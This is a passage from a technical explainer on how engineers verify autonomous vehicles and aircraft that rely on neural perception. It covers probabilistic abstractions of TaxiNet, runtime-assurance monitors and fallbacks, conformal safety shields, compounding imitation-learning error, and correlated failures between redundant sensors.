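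Păsăreanu and colleagues tested the method on a network that advises drones how to avoid each other. The network has five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other drone. They proved 177 regions safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong answers. They didn't try the method on the traffic-light camera, where it would be much harder to use. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels gives a network 1.8 million inputs, and as a car moves, every edge in the scene shifts to different pixels. Two photographs of the same red light, taken a second apart, can therefore have very different pixel values. A region small enough to prove safe might include very few of the images that the camera will take.

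Contracts of any kind also guarantee nothing once an assumption fails. Suppose tests show that the perception network breaks the braking controller's 1 m limit in one image out of a thousand. If a drive produces 300 images, the chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is at most 30%, so the chance of a crash is also at most 30%. This bound is too loose to be useful because it counts every violation as a crash, even though a single bad reading on an empty road does no harm. To get a realistic figure, an engineer has to know what the car does after a bad reading, which the contract doesn't specify.

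### Replacing the network with a table

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of contracts in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They instead use a probabilistic abstraction, a small statistical model that replaces the perception network in the analysis. It gives the probability of each output in each true state. The method doesn't require examining the network's internals, so the network's size doesn't matter.

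Watson and colleagues applied it to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it. They divided the distance into five ranges and the angle into three, which gives 15 states. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the line or more than 35° off its direction.

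The first step is to count. For each true state s, they took images recorded in that state and counted how often the network gave each estimate y. Dividing by the total number of images for that state gives a probability, α(s)(y). The next step is to add the controller g, which turns an estimate into a steering command, and the dynamics f, which give the aircraft's next state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

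P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s)(y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′],

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In words, one takes every estimate the network might give, works out where the aircraft would go as a result, and adds up the probabilities of the estimates that lead to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, and standard software can calculate how likely it is to reach a failure.

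The probabilities depend heavily on the light. When estimating the aircraft's heading, TaxiNet was right for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. In the dark, when the aircraft was on the line and pointing straight along it, the network placed it at a sharp angle 621 times and gave the correct state only 499 times. Watson and colleagues therefore built a separate table for each kind of light.

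### Ten steps in bright and dark light

A much simpler chain shows why this separation matters. Suppose that one wrong heading estimate is harmless because the next correct one repairs it, but that two wrong estimates in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. Let p be the probability that an estimate is right, and let Sₙ be the probability that the aircraft is still on the taxiway after n steps. It can get there in two ways. Either the latest estimate was right, or the latest was wrong and the one before it was right. So

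Sₙ = p·Sₙ₋₁ + (1 − p)·p·Sₙ₋₂,

starting from S₀ = S₁ = 1. With TaxiNet's accuracies, ten steps give the following results.

| Images | Accuracy | Failure within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 91.25% | 6% |
| Dark | 53.87% | 81% |
| Equal mixture of both | 72.56% | 44% |

An engineer who pooled the two sets of images would calculate a 44% risk of failure. That is about seven times the true risk for an aircraft taxiing in good light, and a little over half the true risk for one taxiing in the dark. The network is less than twice as accurate in bright light as in the dark, but failure is about 13 times less likely in bright light because a failure requires two errors.

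The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the one before, which may not be true of successive images of the same taxiway.

### The taxiway and the race track

Watson and colleagues' own model tolerates more error than this chain, because the aircraft can drift for several steps before it fails. They calculated the risk over two 20-step periods, each either bright or dark. The table gives the worst case when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing along it, and the worst case when it has the same chance of starting near the line.

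| Light | Start on the line | Start near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled images throughout | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The pooled figure, which weights the bright and dark conditions by their number of images, is again far from the result for either condition. For an aircraft that starts on the line, the pooled figure is ten times the risk in constant bright light.

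They also modelled a small simulated F1Tenth race car, which estimates its position from laser measurements. From a good starting position, the car failed with a probability of up to 6.9% over four right turns, 33.8% over four left turns and zero over four straights. Given these figures, a designer might accept the car only for clockwise tracks. But a right turn, two straights and a single left turn gave a risk of 51.4%, higher than for four left turns. This risk could not have been predicted from a single failure rate for each type of segment. In a Markov chain, only the car's state carries over from one segment to the next, so the earlier segments must have left the car in a bad position for the last turn.

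The method handles this because it summarises each segment by two things: the probability of failure from every starting state, and the probabilities of the states in which the car ends up otherwise. Engineers can then join the summaries in any order. There is also a rule for journeys of unknown length, which again depends on an invariant. If a condition on the starting state guarantees a risk of at most ε in one period, and still holds at the end of that period for a car that hasn't failed, then the risk over k periods is at most

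1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For TaxiNet in constant bright light, Watson and colleagues found such a condition with ε = 1%. The bound is 9.6% after ten periods and 63% after a hundred. For an arbitrary mixture of light and dark, they used ε = 30.6%, which gives a bound of 84% after only five periods. They caution that their models are very simplified and that readers should not take the probabilities too literally. The comparisons are more useful, since they show which conditions and turns need attention.

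### Allowing for too little data

Watson and colleagues treat the proportions in their tables as exact, but a proportion from a limited number of images is only an estimate. If a detector finds an obstacle in ten images out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 69%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. If it finds the obstacle in a thousand images out of a thousand, the lower limit is 99.6%. The rate can also vary within a single state of the model. A detector may do better at 20 m than at 25 m, although the model treats the two distances as the same.

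Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use a range for each detection probability to allow for both problems. Each range is a confidence interval widened by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes within the state. The result is a range for the risk of the whole system. To be 95% confident in that range, they need higher confidence in each interval. With 20 states, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.75%, so that the chances of error add up to no more than 5%.

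If each state covers a wide range of distances, there are plenty of images for each, but the detection rate varies more within it. The rate hardly varies within narrow states, but there are few images from which to estimate it. Either problem widens the ranges estimated for the detection rate, and the final answer may be too vague to be much use.

They tested the method on automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator, using the widely used YOLO11 detector. They collected 181,000 detection results from cars approaching an obstacle at a steady 6 m/s, and used these to predict the outcome for cars that approached at 20 m/s and tried to brake. In this design the car brakes only while the network detects the obstacle, so a missed detection releases the brakes, which is one of the dangers analysts look for in STPA. The cars crashed in 330 of 500 runs.

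The ranges that Cleaveland and colleagues calculated contained this result for every state size they tried, while the ranges from an older method that used the raw proportions never did. This is good evidence that the extra caution is necessary, though it comes from one simulated obstacle. The guarantee also assumes that the widening is large enough, which depends on a fitted curve that may not match the real detector. Like every method based on counting, this one assumes that the images represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

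### How large a network can be verified

Unlike counting, proofs don't work for networks of any size. According to a 2025 National Academies report, the networks that can be verified are orders of magnitude smaller than the perception models in current use. The cause is the number of cases a proof may have to cover. In the most common kind of network, a neuron outputs zero if its total input is negative and passes the total on otherwise, and a complete proof may have to consider both possibilities for every neuron. The aircraft networks that Teuber and colleagues verified have 270 such neurons, which allows up to 2²⁷⁰, or about 10⁸¹, combinations. Most of these never occur, and a good tool can dismiss many at once, but the largest network the team had verified as of 2024 had only 270 neurons.

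Researchers compare their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered the seventh competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from 8 a year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer can output and splits the problem into cases only when those limits are too loose to settle it. The benchmarks include image classifiers far larger than the aircraft networks.

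The apparent contradiction with the National Academies arises because the two address different questions. In the competition, a typical problem for an image classifier is to determine whether any change to one photograph, up to a small limit, can alter the network's answer. Teuber and colleagues note that tools for such problems sometimes handle hundreds of thousands of neurons, but examine only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Their own proofs cover the network's entire input range, as the controller's half of a composed proof requires.

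The competition also tests networks by themselves. Sasaki (2026) reports on a companion competition that tests networks in a closed loop with a physical system, and describes the two as complementary for this reason. Only four tools took part in the closed-loop competition.

Some of the difficulties are more basic than speed. Until 2026, the language used to state VNN-COMP problems could not express a property involving two different networks, so nobody could use it to ask how a tracker responds to a detector. The new version of the language can express such properties. Ladner and colleagues also had to change how they check reported violations, because many verification methods reason about exact numbers while computers round them. A network's output can therefore fall on one side of a limit in the proof and on the other when the network runs. They now fix the software version and the hardware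 so that everyone at least gets the same answer.

Faster tools would help most with controllers, whose specifications engineers can already write. Even with faster tools, a perception network would still need a specification, and the competition's question about small changes to one photograph is a poor substitute for "detect every pedestrian within 50 m". For a car that relies on cameras, engineers can therefore hope to prove that the controller is safe if perception errors stay within certain limits, but they have to measure how often the errors exceed those limits.

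## The view that simple checked components can contain learned ones

Because large perception networks are hard to verify, some engineers leave the learned parts unproved and base the safety argument on a runtime monitor and a simple fallback controller. In this approach, called runtime assurance, the fallback takes over when the monitor finds that the learned part is about to cause a hazard. Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft electronics, says in its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) that the learned component "may still contain surprises", but that the design around it keeps them from affecting safety.

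### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating controllers while the machines ran. It pairs a complicated controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor selects which one controls the machine.

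On a car, the complicated controller could include all the learned planning, and the simple one might do nothing except brake. The system then repeats four steps, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The learned planner proposes a command, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the car could be at the next check if it carries out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still stop the car safely from there.
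4. If it could, the switch passes on the planner's command. If not, the fallback brakes.

Engineers have to prove that the monitor's calculation is right, that the switch works, and that the fallback can stop the car from every state in which the monitor relies on it. The fallback doesn't have to change lanes or find a route. Engineers prove nothing about the planner, so its size doesn't matter. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can propose anything, but it controls the machine only while the monitor allows it.

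The monitor's rule resembles Teuber and colleagues' control envelope. They had to search each network for violations in advance, which is feasible only for small networks. A monitor blocks violations as they arise, so it can be used with a network of any size. Developers can also replace the planner without redoing the proof, but the new planner may trigger the fallback more often, and the proof doesn't limit how often that happens.

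### Switching while there is still room to stop

The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and full braking. To stop, the car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

At 20 m/s the car needs 43.3 m to stop, so a monitor that acts at 40 m is too late, even though the car is still two seconds from the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between checks, so the monitor must act at the first check where the distance is below 45.3 m. At 10 m/s the car needs only 13.3 m to stop, so the limit also has to change with speed.

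Moving traffic makes the switching rule harder to design. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in a Simplex system. The paper's monitor uses reachability analysis during driving to calculate the positions that the vehicle and its opponents could reach. It switches to the fallback if the vehicle's reachable positions overlap with an obstacle or with an opponent's reachable positions. The more freely the other vehicles can move, the earlier the fallback has to take over.

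It may also be hard to prove in advance that a fallback is safe in every situation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. The system accepts a command only if it can find an escape plan that would be safe to follow afterwards. If it can't, it follows the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, this provably prevents collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes give unsafe commands.

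In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the learned controller and to retrain it during operation.

### An aviation standard and a Cessna

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which the standards organisation ASTM lists as active. The title of the previous version, F3269-17, referred only to unmanned aircraft. ASTM developed the new version with unmanned aircraft in mind too, but it may apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft.

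The standard calls for a safety monitor, a switch, an input manager for incoming data, and a fallback called the recovery function. These parts must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the component they contain doesn't have to. Developers can therefore use a neural network for that component, or a car part whose maker can't supply the evidence that aviation authorities normally expect. They can also upgrade the component after certification with fewer changes to the approval, which helps a company that retrains its networks often.

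Boeing and Collins tried a design of this kind with a full-size aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the learned part, a network that Boeing trained by trial and error in a simulator to steer one aircraft around another. On request, it produces a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the parts around the network. A backup planner produces a second route, and a runtime selector predicts where both aircraft will go, assesses the two routes and chooses one.

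The demonstration took place in 2021 near Moses Lake, Washington, with a Cessna Caravan. Osipychev and colleagues reserved the flight data for a separate paper, so their statistics come from simulation. In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. The researchers considered the failure rate too high for the network to work alone and concluded that it needed a safety layer.

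These figures show why the network needs a monitor, but they don't measure how well the monitor works. In most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable, even if a backup planner had taken over immediately.

Cofer also reports that a verification tool found a case where the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum allowed distance. A working selector could reject the resulting route even if nobody had known about the defect, which is the main attraction of runtime assurance.

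### A correct proof with a wrong distance

Boeing's planner received positions from satellite navigation and ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast where they are. Pedestrians broadcast nothing, so a car's monitor has to get their distance from sensors. Suppose the braking monitor uses the same perception network as the planner, and the network overstates distances by 10%. The monitor acts when the reported distance falls to 43.3 m, but the true distance is then

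43.3/1.1 = 39.4 m.

The car still needs 43.3 m, so it would stop about 4 m too late. It reaches the obstacle at

√(2 × 6 × 3.9) ≈ 7 m/s,

or about 25 km/h. The proof held and its input was wrong. The monitor calculated correctly, the switch worked and the fallback braked as hard as the engineers had promised.

The result is worse if the network misses a pedestrian altogether, because the monitor then has no distance to check and never acts. A monitor that shares the planner's perception can protect the car from bad planning, but it also misses whatever that perception misses.

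### When braking is the wrong response

Even with perfect distance measurements, the fallback may create a new hazard. Suppose the car brakes at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s while a truck follows at the same speed, and the truck's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car stops in 33 m. The truck travels 20 m before braking and 50 m while braking, so it will hit the car unless it was at least 37 m behind. The proof that the car stops before an obstacle doesn't cover this rear collision.

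Some machines have no obviously safe state to fall back to. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and pulling over was the wrong fallback for the Cruise taxi in San Francisco. A human driver is not always a good fallback either. At 20 m/s, a driver who needs three seconds to take over travels 60 m before acting, while the whole braking manoeuvre needs only 43 m.

A cautious monitor also produces false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks, it will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. With 1,000 cars driving at once, that is about 36 false alarms an hour. This gives operators a strong reason to loosen the threshold or add a delay, as Uber did with its one-second pause before hard braking. At 20 m/s, a further one-second pause uses up 20 of the 43.3 m in the example, and the car hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s. The proof allowed for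 only half a second of delay, so it no longer applies to the car.

Monitors can also interfere with one another. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The design includes collision avoidance, a geofence (a boundary that the aircraft must not cross), and a human safety pilot ready to take control. If the other aircraft is close on the left and the boundary is close on the right, the collision monitor could command a right turn that the geofence monitor forbids. As with the telephone features, each monitor may be correct on its own, but engineers still have to decide which takes priority or prove that the aircraft can never get into this position.

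### Separate sensors and wider margins

One way to avoid shared blind spots is to give the monitor its own sensors. A radar can measure the distance to an object without recognising it, although conditions such as heavy rain may affect both the radar and the camera. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA drone tests in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports a demonstration in which a neural network taxied an aircraft and several kinds of monitor kept the system safe despite defects in the network.

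The Tempe crash gives a rough idea of what a separate sensor could add, because Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg in good time. Suppose a simple monitor had used that radar directly and braked for anything in the car's lane. She was partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 27 m away and travelling at about 18 m/s. With the same half-second delay and 6 m/s² of braking, the car would have slowed to about 10 m/s before hitting her, and she might have survived. To stop in time, it had to react when it was 36 m away, before she entered the lane, so the monitor would have needed to predict that she would keep walking. A monitor that makes such predictions is no longer very simple, and it will sometimes wrongly predict that people who stop at the kerb will keep walking.

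Engineers can also keep the same perception network and widen the margin. If they know the network never overstates distances by more than 10%, the monitor can brake at a reported 47.7 m instead of 43.3 m, and the car will stop in time even with the largest error. If the error can reach 30%, the threshold rises to 56.3 m, and a car with accurate readings stops 13 m early. Wider margins cause more unnecessary braking, and engineers still need evidence for the 10% or 30% bound, which the network doesn't provide.

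### Reporting every plausible position

Conformal prediction is a statistical way to obtain such a margin from test images. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses (*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, 2025).

Suppose a network estimates whether an aircraft is to the left of a taxiway's centreline, on it or to the right. Its developers take 99 images from outside the training data, with known answers. They score each image by subtracting from 1 the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so high scores mean bad mistakes. To produce sets of positions that contain the true one 95% of the time, they sort the scores and take the 95th lowest. If that score is 0.9, the set for each new image includes every position to which the network gives a probability of at least 10%.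 For an image where the network gives 55% to the left, 38% to the centre and 7% to the right, the set contains the left and the centre.

The method works because a new image from the same source as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This is true of any network, however large or inaccurate, but a poor network produces bigger sets.

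Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used these sets to build a shield, a monitor that removes unsafe actions from a controller's options. They first assumed that the aircraft always knows its true position and heading. For each action, they calculated the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next five steps, where failure means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The shield forbids the action if this probability is above a limit, λ. The conformal version allows an action only if the first shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the aircraft might be near either edge of the taxiway, this can rule out turning left, turning right and going straight on, which leaves no permitted action.

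They tested the shield in a simulator, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They used 5,500 camera images for training, calibration and testing. The conformal shield generally reduced failures compared with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate. Raising the required probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but the sets grew and the robot got stuck more often. At 95%, the robot could complete its runs more often than with the single-estimate shield, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

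The mathematical guarantee is limited. For an aircraft that always knows its position and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues proved that the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

At the strictest setting, λ = 0.1, this bound reaches 96% after 30 steps. The paper leaves a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images must come from the same source as the images in use, but the shield changes where the aircraft goes and so which images its camera records.

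### How often the shielded aircraft gets stuck

Two of the same researchers later measured this trade-off in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026). They ran the conformal shield in 200 simulated taxiing runs of up to 20 steps at each setting. At the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5% of the runs failed, 85.5% got stuck, and 2% finished. At the setting with the most completed runs, 25% finished and nearly all the others failed.

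Their own shield also uses earlier observations. It starts from a table of the network's error rates, given as ranges like those of Cleaveland and colleagues. It combines the table with the observations so far to calculate a range for the probability that the aircraft is in each state. In a small example with two states, one observation changes the range for the first state from 40–60% to 54–87%. If an action is safe only in that state, the shield uses the lower figure, 54%, and blocks the action if the designer requires 60% confidence.

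In the comparison with the conformal shield, this design at its safest setting failed in 32% of runs, got stuck in 46% and finished 22%. A simpler version, which ignored the ranges and tracked a single probability for each state, finished 38% at its best setting. No shield in the comparison finished even half of its runs. The formal guarantee is also modest. If each action has at least a 95% chance of being one that the original shield would allow, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

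The shields did much better at balancing a pole on a moving cart, where 97% to 99% of runs finished at the best settings and none got stuck. Scarbro and Mangal say this is because each observation in that task almost identifies the true state. A shield can act cautiously when the state is uncertain, but it cannot recover information that the perception network failed to detect.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) offers a guarantee for a whole closed-loop run, even when the surroundings differ from those in training. It assumes that the prediction sets remain valid and that the planner can find a safe plan at every step. The second assumption excludes runs in which the system gets stuck, as it did in most of the conformal shield's safest runs. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck aircraft could take another reading, go straight on, halt or alert a human operator. Engineers would still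 have to show that the chosen response is safe when the aircraft's position is uncertain.

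## Whether component errors stay small and independent in a closed loop

The shield on the taxiing aircraft affected which images the camera recorded next. In any closed loop, this kind of feedback makes it hard to calculate the system's failure rate from those of its components. Multiplying failure rates worked for the two valves because their failures were independent. Doing the same for learned components requires knowing that an error now doesn't make another more likely a moment later, and that two components rarely err on the same image. The Markov chain for the taxiway depends on assumptions like these, and so does the case for adding a second sensor as a backup.

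### How one mistake leads to the next

Suppose a network learns to steer by imitating recordings of a careful human driver. The driver rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from anywhere else. If one steering error puts the car half a metre to the left, the next image differs from nearly everything in the training data. The network is then more likely to err again, which can take the car even further from familiar views, a problem researchers call compounding error.

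Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get, which Ross and Bagnell had derived in an earlier paper. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the driver, measured on the situations the driver encounters. Let T be the number of steps in the drive, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then the network's total cost exceeds the driver's by at most

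T²ε.

If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the limit would be Tε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step. When mistakes do affect later inputs, the limit is T²ε, because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps after it. For a network that errs once in 10,000 steps, on a drive of 1,000 steps (less than two minutes at ten steps a second), Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 100.

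This is a worst case, but some problems come fairly close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each of a predictor's outputs becomes its next input. With the same ε and T, their formula for that problem gives about 47 mistakes.

If a network errs with probability 0.0001 after a correct step and with probability q after a wrong one, the outcome can be 0.1 or nearly 50, depending on q.

| q | Expected wrong steps in 1,000 |
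|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 9 |
| 1 | 48 |

All four networks have the same error rate on the human driver's recordings and differ only in how quickly they recover, so a test on those recordings can't distinguish them.

### Training on the network's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a network on the expert's recordings.
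2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new network on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the networks has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε measures errors in the situations the networks themselves get into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always recover within five steps, u would be about 5, and the earlier example would give 0.5 instead of 100.

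The method outperformed earlier ones in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*, where crashes do no harm. On a road, the second step requires either a safety driver or a simulator whose images resemble the real ones closely enough. An expert must also be available to label the new situations, and a single network must be able to learn all the answers. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and neural networks generally don't have one.

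The recovery assumption is the hardest of these to satisfy near an accident, because no expert can undo a collision. In that case u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before. DAgger's data can also go out of date. If developers replace the perception network, the car may get into situations that none of the earlier rounds covered. This dependence of the data on the perception network is another form of entanglement.

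Joint training alone doesn't remove the problem, because a network trained end to end on recordings of human driving has learned only from situations that human drivers got into.

### What recorded data can predict

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well errors on recorded data predict closed-loop driving in simulation, using 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They found an even weaker relationship than earlier studies had reported. They attribute this to compounding errors, recordings that are nearly all uneventful, and the usual way of measuring error. A path one metre from the human driver's gets the same score whether that metre is empty or contains another car.

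Giving more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain made those errors a better predictor of closed-loop driving. The uncertainty estimate came from running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. The weighting improved the correlation with closed-loop driving by over 13%, and by more in tests with a large remote-controlled car.

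*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* used the same simulated routes and found much stronger correlations, including 0.90 between detectors' average precision and their number of collisions. The difference may be due partly to what each study tested. Aich and colleagues' networks controlled the car's movements, so their errors affected those movements directly. In the detector study, the detector's output passed through a tracker and a planner before it affected the steering, and the tracker passed an object to the planner only after following it for four frames in a row. The simulator also gave the planner the correct lane and traffic lights.

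The gap between component tests and closed-loop behaviour also appears outside driving. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes it in digital twins, which are computer models that follow a physical machine and help to control it. Developers typically evaluate a twin's components in isolation, although errors can spread between them once they are connected.

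### Misses that last

A detector's errors can persist even if they don't affect the car's movements. If a pedestrian's coat blends into a hedge in one image, it will probably do so a tenth of a second later.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in five given images in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If each miss leads to another with probability 0.9, the figure is

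0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66%.

Suppose a detector processes ten images a second, with a pedestrian always in view, and misses the pedestrian in 1% of images on average. If the misses are independent, it would lose the pedestrian for five or more images in a row about once in 32 years. If misses tend to persist from one image to the next, this would happen about every two and a half minutes.

The 0.9 is an invented figure, but real misses can last much longer than they would if they were independent. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors on public driving recordings. One of them, BEVFusion, combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In one scene, it missed the vehicle ahead in the car's own lane for 38 consecutive frames, or about 19 seconds. BEVFusion found about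 60% of the cars in that dataset. If its misses were independent, the probability of 38 in a row would be 0.4³⁸, less than one in a quadrillion.

Kaul and colleagues chose this scene as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such long misses are. They also counted a vehicle as missed if the detector placed it more than 2 m from its true position, so BEVFusion may have detected something there, but the errors were clearly not independent either way.

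False detections can persist too. In another recording, a different system reported a nonexistent object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. A rule that waits for four detections in a row would not have removed it. If false detections appear independently in 1% of images, the probability that four given images in a row all contain one is one in 100 million. If the rate is still 1% but each false detection is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability rises to about one in 137. The rule also delays the response to a real pedestrian by three images, or 0.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 6 m.

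Engineers can account for persistent misses by measuring how long misses last as well as how often they occur. SMIRK's limit on sequences of five images partly does this. The measurements have to come from many separate encounters, because a thousand images of one pedestrian contain much less information than one image of each of a thousand pedestrians.

### When two detectors miss the same object

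A second detector is the usual protection against the first one's mistakes. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, show how quickly this advantage shrinks when the misses are related. Let p be the miss rate of each detector, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. For small p, the probability that both miss is about

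ρp + p².

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

They measured this correlation for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Changing the second network's design made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlations more, but only to about 0.58 and 0.66. Some images are probably hard for any network of this kind.

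Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero by penalising shared errors during training, but this made the individual networks less accurate. They also imitated different sensors by showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, but the errors were still far from independent. The networks that classified letters and photographs misclassified 9% to 34% of their images, so the exact figures may not apply to a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000.

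Cameras and lidar use different physical signals, so their errors should have less in common. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings and noted which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. The table gives the miss rates calculated from their counts. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

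| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Within 10 m, adding lidar to the camera reduces the share of missed objects from 18.7% to 5.2%. Multiplying the two sensors' miss rates, which assumes their errors are independent, would predict 2.9%. These counts imply a correlation between the sensors' misses of about 0.16 within 10 m and 0.40 over all distances. The second figure is higher partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

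These were research detectors, and the count includes traffic cones and partly hidden objects, so the miss rates are weak evidence about cars on the road. Cao and colleagues found that with better detectors, fewer objects were missed by both sensors. They did not study weather or lighting, which could cause more shared misses.

Other common causes of failure arise after the sensors collect their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and one in ten of those misses comes from a fault in a computer that both detectors use. Both then fail together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

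A manufacturer could try to prove that the correlation is low enough to ignore, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that ρ would have to be about as small as p, here one in 1,000. Confirming this would take roughly three million test cases, about as many as testing the pair directly for a joint failure rate of one in a million. A backup sensor, or a runtime monitor with its own radar, can therefore make a car much safer without making its safety much easier to prove.

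### When feedback corrects errors

A closed loop can also make errors less harmful. Suppose a controller halves the car's distance from the lane's centre at every step, but faulty steering then pushes the car 0.2 m to the right. Without feedback, the car would be 20 m off course after 100 steps. With feedback, its distance from the centre changes from x to

0.5x + 0.2,

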